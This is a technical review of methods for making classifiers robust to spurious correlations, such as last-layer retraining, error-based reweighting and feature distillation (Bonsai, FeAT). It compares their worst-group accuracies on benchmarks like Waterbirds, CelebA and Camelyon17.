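A network that mistakes waterbirds on land for landbirds may lack the features needed to tell the birds apart, or it may have them but give them too little weight in the last layer. A developer has to train the whole network differently in the first case, but only has to train a new last layer in the second. The developer can't tell which case applies from worst-group accuracy alone, because it depends on both the representation and the last layer.

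Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated the features a network learns from those it uses by removing the background at test time. They trained ImageNet-pretrained networks by ERM on versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on the usual pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training pictures | Worst group, birds on scenery | Worst group, birds on grey |
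|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that never saw a mismatched background recognised birds on a grey background about as well as the one trained on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a strong background score can outweigh a correct bird score. When they reversed the task, so that networks predicted the background and the bird was the spurious cue, the bird interfered in the same way. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on whole pictures and 93.1% with the birds removed, so these networks do not simply prefer backgrounds.

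### Retraining the last layer

If the features are there, new weights should be enough to use them. Kirichenko and colleagues call their procedure Deep Feature Reweighting:

1. Train the network by ERM on the full training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest. Compute the features of each image in a held-out set that has group labels, and rescale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
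3. Keep every example from the smallest group and an equal number, drawn at random, from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the features of this balanced set, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times and average the weights.

The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which matters because Waterbirds has only about 500 balanced examples for 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.

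The table compares the refit with ERM and with published results for group DRO. CivilComments is a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with the label "toxic".

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Refit, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Refit, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
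| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Unlike group DRO, the refit needs group labels only for the validation set, which has about 1,200 images in Waterbirds. However, a balanced set of 500 of those images contains about 125 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the whole training set. These extra minority examples may account for part of the gain, since training an entire ImageNet network on the balanced validation images alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.3%. They cannot account for all of it, because a refit on a balanced subset of the original training set reached 90.2%.

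Hyperparameters also mattered less after the refit. Across eight settings on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% under ERM and from 88.0% to 93.1% after refitting. The network that scored best under ERM reached only 89.5% after the refit, so worst-group accuracy before the refit was a poor guide to which representation was best.

In a stricter test, Kirichenko and colleagues left the minority groups out of the first stage of training and used them only to refit the last layer. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 21.7% to 89.0%, higher than the 80.7% they got when the network had already trained on the minority examples used for the refit. They explain that a network fits its training examples so closely that the features it computes for them no longer resemble those of new images. Roder and Schweighofer's low score for last-layer retraining without minority examples,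 15.1% on Waterbirds, is compatible with this result, because the network could form its representation without those examples but needed them in the refit to learn which features to ignore.

### Where the features come from

Much of the representation useful for Waterbirds exists before the network is trained on that dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracy after refitting on balanced validation data.

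| Training of the representation | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The benchmark's own training set only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then the benchmark | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Training on Waterbirds improved on the ImageNet features by only about four points, so it is weak evidence that ERM learns core cues from data with a strong spurious correlation. CelebA, which has about 34 times as many training images, provides better evidence because a network trained on it without pretraining came within a few points of the best result.

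Experiments on coloured digits, which used no pretraining, give further evidence. With five labels and five colours, a small network had a worst-group accuracy of 40.8% when colour matched the label in 95% of training images, and a refit raised it to 91.6%. When colour matched the label in 99.5% of images, the accuracy was 0% before the refit and 80.4% after. A network trained without the correlation scored 94.5%, so the correlation left much of the core cue in the representation but made the representation less useful.

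A small adjustment can also get large pretrained models to use features they already have. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, adjusted only CLIP's projection layers, which map its image and text features into a shared space. Training these layers with losses designed to separate birds from backgrounds gave higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds than ERM, by 23 points for one version of CLIP and 32 points for another, at the same average accuracy.

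### Balance or a better classifier?

Earlier studies reported that last-layer retraining helps even when the held-out set is as skewed as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) initially suspected that neural collapse explained this, but *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* reports no sign of it within the usual training time on four benchmarks. In neural collapse, the features of all training images with the same label shrink towards a single point. Majority examples would dominate that point, while held-out images would remain spread out, so retraining on them could produce a fairer classifier.

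Group balance was the explanation that held up. Refitting gave no improvement over ERM when the held-out set had the same group proportions as the training set, and large gains when it was more balanced. Balancing only the labels can also improve group balance. In CelebA, blond men are about 1% of the portraits and all blond people about 15%, so balancing the labels to make half the examples blond raises the share of blond men to about 3%. A refit therefore needs some information that makes minority examples count for more, though it need not be a group label.

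### Are ERM features enough for a new environment?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, extended the argument to environments absent from training. They trained a ResNet-50 by ERM on the training environments of several benchmarks, froze it, and refitted the last layer with labelled data from all environments, including the test environment. They called this "cheating", although they did not use the test images for the refit.

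Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points above that of the best existing methods and usually close to that of a network trained throughout on data from every environment, though a gap of about five points remained in a few environments. The same refit on the original pretrained features was less accurate, so ERM on the training environments had improved the representation. Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded that ERM may already learn sufficient features and that the main difficulty is finding a robust last layer, although results on the hospital images of Camelyon17 are evidence against this conclusion.

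The experiment shows that a good last layer exists for these features, but finding it required labels that a user facing a new environment would not have. It also does not show which cues that layer uses. A layer fitted to data from a new hospital can exploit a spurious cue specific to that hospital. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that a sufficient representation need not correspond to meaningful features.

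They also proposed a method that does not need test labels. It rescales the features of each training environment to remove differences in their variances and correlations, then fits one classifier to all the environments. A constraint keeps the average features of an environment from favouring any label. The method did as well as earlier methods or better, but fell well short of the labelled refit.

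### Skin lesions and coloured patches

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the refit on Waterbirds and on ISIC, a collection of skin photographs. Nearly half of the 17,881 benign cases in ISIC show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the 2,513 malignant cases do. To create the missing group, they pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images.

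On Waterbirds, accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 72.9% to 92.6%, and no group scored below 91% after the refit. The results on ISIC were more mixed.

| ISIC group | ERM | After refit |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under ERM, and accuracy on that group rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. By the usual definition, worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the worst group.

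Le and colleagues then examined what individual features respond to. Some responded mainly to the lesion and others mainly to the patch, and the refit could keep the lesion features and drop the patch features. But some features responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. A linear layer can only change the weight of such a feature as a whole, so it can't keep the response to the lesion while removing the response to the patch. These observations come from selected images, and they caution that the maps they used to locate each response may be inaccurate.

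The accuracies alone do not show that mixed features caused the shortfall. The balanced set had only 60 images per group, and the refit gave zero weight to 96% of the features. Pasting may also have left traces that occur only in malignant images, and the new last layer could have learned to detect them. That would help explain why it did better on malignant images with a patch than on malignant images without one.

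In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead shape the representation during training. Differences in average features between groups with the same label give a spurious direction, and differences between labels within an environment give a core direction. A penalty pushes the classifier away from the spurious direction and towards the core one. Worst-group accuracy reached 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, slightly lower than the refits of Kirichenko and colleagues on Waterbirds and three points higher on CelebA. But the two papers' ERM baselines on CelebA differ by almost 16 points, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the representation was the limiting factor.

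### Finding minority examples through errors

Without group labels, a developer can try to use a first network's mistakes to infer which examples contradict the spurious cue. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a first network briefly, then train a second network on the same data with each example the first network got wrong repeated λ times. The developer has to choose λ.

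The method in *Learning from Failure* (2020) trains two networks at once and makes the first deliberately biased. If *p* is the probability that the first network gives to the correct label, its loss is (1 − *p*^*q*)/*q*, with *q* between 0 and 1. The gradient equals that of the ordinary logistic loss multiplied by *p*^*q*, so examples the network already gets right have more influence. The second network weights each example by

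loss of first network / (loss of first network + loss of second network)

Suppose that for a waterbird on land, the first network gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.5. The losses are 2.30 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.77. For a waterbird on water with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9, the weight is 0.09.

Both methods assume that the spurious cue fails on the examples the first network misclassifies. Liu and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds with group labels that the method had not used. Each group's share of the errors is approximately its share of the training set multiplied by how over-represented it was among the errors.

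| Group | Share of training set | Over-representation among errors | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 15.92 times | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 6.97 times | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 2.40 times | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 0.02 times | 1% |

The errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but more than half of all errors were waterbirds on their usual background. Liu and colleagues suggest that these errors appear because waterbirds are the rarer label. Repeating them helped, since worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% without them. Replacing every error with a random image from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. Worst-group accuracy therefore depended on the mix of groups rather than the particular images, which fits Hill and colleagues' finding about balance.

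The assumption holds less well on MultiNLI, where the worst group was 2.2 times as common among the errors as in the training set, and worst-group accuracy rose only from 67.9% to 72.6%. An image can also be misclassified because it is ambiguous or mislabeled, and repeating a mislabeled image makes the second network more likely to learn the wrong label.

Neither method fully avoids group labels, because the developer has to choose settings such as λ and the length of the first run. The table gives worst-group test accuracy when Liu and colleagues chose these settings using either worst-group or average validation accuracy.

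| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Both methods fell below ERM when their settings were chosen by average accuracy. ERM reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy. A small number of group labels may be enough for choosing settings, however. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, about 120 images, but dropped to 76.0% with a twentieth.

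### Reading a representation with a linear layer

Refitting the last layer can succeed even if the network did not learn the core cue from its training data, because features learned for one task can happen to be useful for another. Kirichenko and colleagues used the stacked pictures of Shah and colleagues, which have a 0 or 1 on top as the spurious cue and a harder image below as the core cue. When the two always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%, but the network could still tell coats from dresses in the lower half after a refit. As a control, they trained a network only on the upper digits and refitted its last layer for the lower images. It reached 92.1% on the clothes, about as high as the network trained on both halves.

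For cars and trucks, the control reached only 61.4% accuracy, and the network trained on both halves did about as well when the cues always agreed in training. When 1% of the training examples broke the correlation, refitting the last layer brought accuracy close to that of a network trained on the vehicles alone. These few exceptions changed what the representation contained, so the last layer is not always the only problem.

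Refitting the last layer is also limited to the features that reach it. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue that networks can discard important attributes before the last layer. They refitted a classifier on selected features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Retraining more layers is not an equivalent remedy when balanced data are scarce. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds set and got a worst-group accuracy of 35.6%.

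Even with the same features, the result depends on how the last layer is fitted. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that the maximum-margin classifier favours directions in which the features vary most. It minimises

Σ *v*ₖ² / λₖ

while keeping every training example on the correct side by a fixed margin. Here λₖ is the variance along direction *k*, and *v*ₖ is the weight after rescaling that direction to variance 1. The same *v*ₖ costs 25 times less along a direction with variance 25 than along one with variance 1. If the background varies more than the bird in the representation, the classifier can rely on the background even though the features for the bird are available.

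Whitening rescales the features so that every direction has variance 1 and none are correlated, which removes this preference without group labels. Deep Feature Reweighting also rescales the features, but it leaves the correlations between them in place. In simulations with 1,000 examples and a spurious cue that matched the label in 90% of them, whitening brought worst-group accuracy close to 100% as long as there were fewer noise features than examples.

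But whitening does not identify which cue is spurious. Holstege and colleagues derive the weights that the classifier approaches as the data grow, for the case with more noise features than examples. With the same 90% match, their formula implies that the spurious cue contributes about 2% as much as the core cue when both cues have a noise level of 0.1, and 59% as much when the noise level is 1.

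## Experiments that combine features through distillation

If one network detects a bird's shape and another detects the background, refitting the last layer of either one cannot combine the two cues. A developer can instead train several networks and distill their features into a single student network. This helps only if the networks have learned different features and the training objective rewards the student for learning all of them.

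### Why separate networks hold different features

In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) asked why it helps to average the outputs of networks that differ only in their random seed. The table gives their results for a ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
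| One network trained on the labels | 76.4% |
| Average of ten such networks | 81.1% |
| Ten networks trained together as one sum | 73.2% |
| One student of the ten-network average | 79.0% |
| One student of a single network | 78.1% |

Training the same ten networks together gave a worse result than training one, so the gain from averaging does not come from size. The student, a single network, recovered more than half of that gain, which shows that one network can store much of what the ten learned.

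Their explanation is that an object can be recognised from several "views". A car has headlights, wheels and windows, and any one of them is usually enough. In a thought experiment, each of two labels, say "car" and "cat", has two features. Both features of the correct label appear in 80% of pictures. In the other 20%, only one appears, and each feature is equally likely to be missing. Every picture also contains a faint trace of one feature of the other label, as when a headlight looks a little like a cat's eye.

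A network trained on such pictures quickly learns one feature for each label. That feature is enough to classify 90% of the examples, which then contribute almost nothing to the gradient, much as in gradient starvation. The network memorises the remaining 10% using incidental noise, so it reaches 100% accuracy in training but only 90% on new pictures. The random starting weights decide which feature it learns. Each feature has an even chance, so the probability that ten networks all learn the same car feature is 1 in 512.

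The student learns the missing features from the teacher's small outputs. For a picture with car features and a faint cat feature, the teacher, which averages several networks, gives car and cat scores in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A network that has not learned the cat feature gives 2 to 0. Such a student already classifies the picture correctly, so training on the label "car" does not require it to learn the cat feature, but matching the teacher's scores does.

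Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for a two-layer convolutional network. The average of enough networks has at most about a fiftieth of a single network's error, and so does a student trained on that average. A student trained on a single network has at most about half of a single network's error, because it combines the teacher's features with those it learns from its own random seed. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) calls this account a hypothesis about the structure of natural data, and Allen-Zhu and Li provide some evidence for it. When they trained networks on only an eighth of the channels from an intermediate layer, the accuracy of single networks fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, but the accuracy of their average fell only from 80.3% to 78.8%.

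In the thought experiment, all the features are core cues and equally easy to learn, so chance determines which ones a network learns. A spurious cue is often easier to learn than the core cue, and networks may then all rely on it, whatever their seeds. Shah and colleagues' networks, for example, all relied on the linear cue. Combining networks that differ only in their seeds would not help much in that case, so the networks have to differ in some other way.

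### Penalties that are both too strong and too weak

In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) propose Bonsai, a method that forces networks to learn different features by preventing each round of training from relying on the features found in earlier rounds. They developed it after finding that penalties such as IRMv1 and V-REx are hard to use on Coloured MNIST.

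The experiments covered nine methods, most of them penalties, with five strengths each and between 0 and 250 passes of ordinary ERM training beforehand. The penalty strength and stopping point were even chosen by test accuracy. Without the ERM training, all nine methods failed. With it, accuracy varied erratically with the number of passes, and too many could lower it by more than 20 percentage points. No method reached the 72.1% accuracy of a network trained without colour.

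One reason is that a network whose outputs are all close to zero incurs almost no penalty. A randomly initialised network starts near that point, and a strong penalty keeps it there. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a two-layer network trained with a strong IRMv1 penalty from the start learns neither the core feature nor the spurious one. After enough ERM training, a step of IRMv1 strengthens the core feature and weakens the spurious one. But if ERM has barely learned the core feature, IRMv1 weakens it too. In this analysis, the penalty can only strengthen or weaken features that the network has already learned.

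Zhang and colleagues also started six of the methods from the correct solution, a network trained on digits without colour, and used the largest penalty in their search. Test accuracy still fell as training continued, because the networks came to rely more on colour. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalties were too weak to keep the networks at the correct solution, or that rules that use colour can also satisfy the penalties, as Kamath and colleagues had shown for IRMv1. Memorisation may also contribute, since the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties are zero for a network that fits every training label perfectly.

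### Discovering features in rounds

Bonsai separates finding features from choosing among them. In the discovery rounds, it trains a series of networks:

1. Train a network by ERM on all the training data, and stop when its validation results show that it has begun to overfit.
2. Split the training data into group *A*₁, which this network classifies correctly, and group *B*₁, which it gets wrong.
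3. Train a new network from random weights to make the higher of the two groups' average losses as low as possible.
4. For each further round, split the data again by the latest network's answers, add the two new groups to the list, and train another network on the whole list.

From the second round on, the objective is

minimise over Φ and *w*: max over groups *i* of *C*ᵢ(Φ, *w*)

where Φ is the representation, *w* is the last layer, and *C*ᵢ is the average loss on group *i*. Group DRO has the same objective, but here a network's errors define the groups, so nobody has to label the spurious cue. Early stopping matters because a network that memorised every example would leave *B*₁ empty.

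The objective also provides a test of whether a round has found anything new. Zhang and colleagues use a minimax theorem to show that the lowest worst-group loss any last layer can achieve on the old features equals the lowest loss achievable on the mixture of groups that is hardest for those features. If a new network has a lower worst-group loss, it does better on that mixture than any last layer on the old features could, so its representation must contain something useful that the old one lacked.

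In Coloured MNIST, for example, the first network learns colour, so *A*₁ contains the 85% of training images in which colour predicts the label correctly, and *B*₁ contains the other 15%. Shape does so in 75% of each group, because its errors are independent of those in colour.

| Rule | Accuracy on *A*₁ | Accuracy on *B*₁ | Loss on *A*₁ | Loss on *B*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, with 85% confidence | 100% | 0% | 0.16 | 1.90 |
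| Even odds for every image | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Shape, with 75% confidence | 75% | 75% | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Any use of colour that lowers the loss on one group raises it on the other. When colour is the only feature available, the best last layer therefore ignores it and gives even odds, with a worst-group loss of 0.69. Using shape lowers the worst-group loss to 0.56, so the second network learns shape even though colour is the better predictor overall.

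Chen and colleagues measured these steps with a related method. After one round, their network scored 85.1% on the training data and 11.1% on the test data. After two rounds, it scored 71.9% and 70.6%. The colour rule would score 85% on the training data and 10% on the test data, and the shape rule would score 75% on both.

A third round would yield no new features from these data. Shape now predicts correctly on all of *A*₂ and incorrectly on all of *B*₂, just as colour does on *A*₁ and *B*₁. No combination of the two cues gives a loss below 0.69 on all four groups, so a third network could do better than chance on all four only by fitting noise.

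### Putting the features into one network

In the synthesis round, Bonsai distils the discovered networks into one student. The student has a single representation and a separate linear last layer, or head, for each discovered network. Each discovered network labels all the training images, and the corresponding head learns to reproduce those "pseudo-labels". For *K* networks, the student minimises

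Σₖ [ average of ℓ(*w*ₖ ∘ Φ(*x*), *y*ᵏ) over *A* + average of ℓ(*w*ₖ ∘ Φ(*x*), *y*ᵏ) over all other images ]

Here *y*ᵏ is the pseudo-label from network *k*, and *A* contains the images that every network classified correctly. In Coloured MNIST, *A* would hold about 64% of the images if one network used only colour and the other only shape. Both heads have the same target on these images, so the student could match both targets with either cue. Averaging separately over the remaining 36% gives each of those images about 1.8 times as much weight as an image in *A*. They include the 32.5% of all images on which colour and shape disagree, where the student needs both cues because one head has to follow colour and the other shape.

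The heads are linear so that the representation has to extract the features needed to predict the pseudo-labels. If each head were a deep network, the representation could pass on the original image unchanged, and the heads could still reproduce every pseudo-label.

The developer then replaces the separate heads with a new last layer and trains it with ERM or a penalty such as IRMv1. The representation can stay fixed ("frozen") or continue to change.

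### Results on coloured digits

The table shows test accuracy on Coloured MNIST for different starting points. IGA penalises differences between the environments' gradients, and CLOvE penalises misplaced confidence.

| Final training | Random start | ERM start | Bonsai start | Bonsai, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| V-REx | 53.1% | 69.3% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
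| Spectral decoupling | 49.8% | 65.5% | 69.8% | 70.4% |
| IGA | 51.8% | 50.7% | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| Fishr | 53.9% | 69.2% | 70.2% | 69.4% |
| CLOvE | 43.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% | 68.4% |
| ERM | 27.3% | 27.3% | 43.4% | 35.6% |

With frozen Bonsai features, all six penalties came within four points of the network trained without colour. IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr improved by one point or less over an ERM start. However, Zhang and colleagues chose the settings, including the length of the ERM training, by test accuracy. They point out that this favours the ERM start, whose results depend heavily on that length.

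ERM still failed with the Bonsai features. The representation gives a method both cues to choose from, but ERM chooses the wrong one.

Bonsai's second network already relies on shape here, but using it alone, without the synthesis, would be risky on other data. Some methods also aim for the second-easiest cue, and Zhang and colleagues include Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure among them. To show the risk, they built Inverse Coloured MNIST, in which shape predicts the training labels better than colour. A network's errors are then mostly images where shape is misleading, so a method that concentrates on those errors pushes the network to rely on colour.

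Predict then Interpolate, one method of this kind, reached 70.9% accuracy on the original dataset but 51.0% on the inverse version. With frozen Bonsai features, V-REx scored 69.9% on the original and 84.0% on the inverse, IRMv1 scored 69.9% and 80.3%, and ERM scored 35.6% and 71.7%. Bonsai keeps the features from both rounds, so it can be used without knowing in advance in which round the core cue will appear.

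### Tumour images from five hospitals

Camelyon17 is a less artificial test. It contains microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, whose equipment and procedures may differ. The task is to tell whether the centre of each image contains a tumour. Three hospitals supply the 302,436 training images, one supplies the 85,054 test images, and the fifth supplies images for choosing hyperparameters. The standard protocol also allows in-distribution tuning on a pooled validation set of 33,560 images from the training hospitals.

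Zhang and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network, with five random seeds. The table gives the mean test accuracy and its standard deviation across seeds.

| Representation | Final training | Tuned on training hospitals | Tuned on another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ERM network | ERM | 66.6 ± 9.8% | 70.2 ± 8.7% |
| ERM features, frozen | V-REx | 69.6 ± 10.5% | 70.6 ± 10.0% |
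| Two-round Bonsai, not frozen | ERM | 72.8 ± 3.2% | 74.7 ± 4.3% |
| Two-round Bonsai, frozen | ERM | 78.2 ± 2.6% | 78.6 ± 2.6% |
| Two-round Bonsai, frozen | V-REx | 77.9 ± 2.7% | 79.5 ± 2.7% |
| Three-round Bonsai, frozen | ERM | 72.9 ± 5.3% | 73.3 ± 5.3% |

With in-distribution tuning, frozen two-round features raised ERM's accuracy by 11.6 points. This gain is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to the seeds alone. ERM, IRMv1, V-REx and CLOvE scored within half a point of each other on these features, so the penalties made almost no difference. On Coloured MNIST, by contrast, ERM failed even with good features.

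A third round made the result worse. Used alone, the three discovery networks scored 66.6%, 73.2% and 61.8% on the test hospital, so the last one had found weaker features. The student also had to fit the additional features into a representation of the same size, which makes distillation harder. Combining features from the first two rounds gave 78.2%, compared with 73.2% for the second network alone, so the gain depended on using both.

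Bonsai also made it easier to choose a model. When training started from an ERM network, test accuracy rose and fell erratically as the penalty weight changed. With frozen Bonsai features, test accuracy changed much more smoothly, and validation accuracy predicted it better. Switching from in-distribution tuning to tuning on another hospital improved ERM by 3.6 points without Bonsai but by only 0.4 points with frozen two-round features, probably because only the last layer still changes, so the candidate models differ less from one another.

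A developer must still make some choices, such as the number of rounds. Choosing two rounds over three because of the test results above would be oracle selection. The quality of the synthesis is easier to check, because a developer can measure how accurately the heads reproduce the pseudo-labels on held-out images from the training hospitals. A strong penalty on large weights lowered this accuracy from 97.4% to 94.9%, and the final test accuracy with ERM fell from 78.2% to 75.2%.

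### Concatenating networks that differ only in their seeds

Bonsai's discovery rounds are more elaborate than retraining with new seeds. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) tested how well the simpler approach works. They trained the same network several times with different seeds, concatenated the representations, and fitted a new last layer to the combined features.

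Zhang and Bottou argue that a single training run tends to discard redundant features. If a network already recognises cars by their wheels, a feature for headlights may add nothing to its accuracy on the training data. Training may then discard that feature, though it could help on new data in which the wheels are hidden. A penalty on large weights makes the loss of such features more likely. On CIFAR-10, a small penalty raised a network's accuracy from 91.4% to 94.9%, but when the features were reused for CIFAR-100, the same penalty lowered accuracy from 49.7% to 29.2%.

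Concatenating features helped more on new tasks than on the original one. Ten networks trained on ImageNet scored 78.4% on it when combined, and a single network scored 75.6%. With a new last layer for iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the combined features scored 49.7% and the single network's features scored 37.9%. A wider network with more weights than all ten together scored 38.7%.

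To get a representation of ordinary size, Zhang and Bottou distilled the networks into a student with one head per network, as in Bonsai's synthesis round. The table shows their Camelyon17 results, with ERM as the final training method and in-distribution tuning.

| Networks combined | Concatenated | Distilled into one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.3 ± 8.0% | 66.9 ± 4.8% |
| 5 | 75.0 ± 2.7% | 69.9 ± 6.9% |
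| 20 | 76.5 ± 0.5% | 73.2 ± 2.3% |
| Two-round Bonsai | – | 78.2 ± 2.6% |

Training with new seeds produced additional useful features, but a student distilled from twenty such networks still scored five points below one distilled from Bonsai's two. This fits the idea that varying the seed is an inefficient way to find a second cue when most runs favour the same one. Distillation also lost some of the benefit of concatenation, although the loss shrank from seven points with two networks to three with twenty.

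Separate heads may help preserve the features. Li, Ravichandran and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Consolidation for Training Expert Students*, found that ordinary distillation from a teacher specialised in one task made the student's features less useful for other tasks. When they trained a student with several heads on unlabelled images, using both specialised teachers and a general one, it learned features that transferred better than the teachers' own.

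Weight averaging is another way to combine networks without making the result larger. It replaces each weight with its mean over several networks:

θ̄ = (θ₁ + … + θₙ)/*n*

Weight averaging does not require training a student, but the networks must have compatible weights. If the same position in the representation responds to wheels in one network and to headlights in another, averaging their weights may produce a feature that detects neither. For this reason, developers usually average networks that started from the same pretrained weights. Chen and colleagues credit weight averaging with some success in producing richer features, but object that it requires several training runs and may discard useful features. Zhang and Bottou did not include it in their Camelyon17 comparison, so their results do not show how it compares with distillation on that dataset.

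### Adding features to the same network

Chen and colleagues have similar objections to Bonsai. It starts each discovery network from scratch and combines the features only at the end, so a developer cannot tell during training whether the student will keep them. Their alternative, feature-augmented training (FeAT), keeps one representation throughout and adds a new last layer in each round. In round *k*, it minimises

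max over *i* of *L*(*B*ᵢ; *w*ₖ ∘ Φ) + λ · Σᵢ *L*(*A*ᵢ; *w*ᵢ ∘ Φ)

*L* is the average loss on a group. The first term trains the new last layer *w*ₖ to work on the examples that earlier rounds got wrong, with the full training set counting as *B*₀. The second term keeps each earlier last layer *w*ᵢ working on the examples it got right, which discourages the representation from losing the features that layer uses. The final model uses the average of all these last layers.

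FeAT can stop when a new round damages old features. On Coloured MNIST, accuracy on the examples to be retained fell from 88.1% in round two to 43.8% in round three, and test accuracy fell from 70.6% to 10.1%, which is the accuracy the colour rule would give. Chen and colleagues used a lighter version that keeps only the latest split, which probably explains the return to colour. Colour predicts the label correctly in about 85% of images whether or not shape does, so training on the latest split no longer discourages its use.

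They also compared the methods on six datasets from WILDS, the benchmark collection that includes Camelyon17. They gave all the methods the same number of training steps, except on RxRx1, where Bonsai and FeAT needed more. All results in the table use ERM as the final training method.

| Dataset and measure | ERM start | Bonsai | FeAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, average accuracy | 74.3% | 74.0% | 77.8% |
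| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 55.5% | 63.3% | 68.1% |
| FMoW satellite images, worst-region accuracy | 33.6% | 31.9% | 33.1% |
| iWildCam wildlife cameras, F1 score | 28.2 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Amazon reviews, accuracy at 10th percentile | 51.1% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| RxRx1 cell images, average accuracy | 30.2% | 24.2% | 30.7% |

Bonsai's advantage on Camelyon17 disappeared in this comparison. It scored four points lower than Zhang and colleagues reported, and the ERM baseline scored almost eight points higher. The equal training budget may have disadvantaged Bonsai, which divides its steps among several networks. But the original gain evidently depends on how both methods are trained. FeAT clearly outperformed ERM only on CivilComments. Its lead on Camelyon17 was smaller than the standard deviation of the ERM results.

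Rosenfeld and colleagues argued that ERM may already learn sufficient features. Zhang and colleagues took the low accuracy of frozen ERM features on Camelyon17 as evidence against this, but they fitted the last layer using only the training hospitals, while Rosenfeld and colleagues also used labels from the test environment. When Chen and colleagues refitted the last layer on a random mixture of training and test data, accuracy on Camelyon17 was 95.1% with ERM features, 95.2% with Bonsai and 95.3% with FeAT. ERM therefore did learn features that work at the test hospital, which weakens Zhang and colleagues' objection. Bonsai's benefit, where it appears, may come from making useful features easier to find with data from the training hospitals alone.

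### Distilling a more robust last layer

*DAFT* (Nasery, Addepalli and colleagues, 2022) also starts from the view that ERM learns useful features but combines them badly. It illustrates this with pictures of shoes and tops on backgrounds that range from red to green, where the colour nearly always predicts the label in training. In an ERM network, only 2 of 32 features were strongly correlated with shape. The network scored 99.9% on pictures from the training distribution and 60% when colour was no longer correlated with the label.

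The proposed remedy for the teacher is to retrain its last layer with adversarial training, which changes each input slightly to raise the loss as much as possible, then trains on the altered input. These changes affected the colour features more than the shape features, so the last layer learned to rely less on colour. Accuracy on pictures without the correlation rose modestly to 64%, while accuracy on familiar pictures fell to 99.5%. Adversarial training of the whole network produced 8 shape features, but they tracked shape less closely, and accuracy without the correlation was only 58%.

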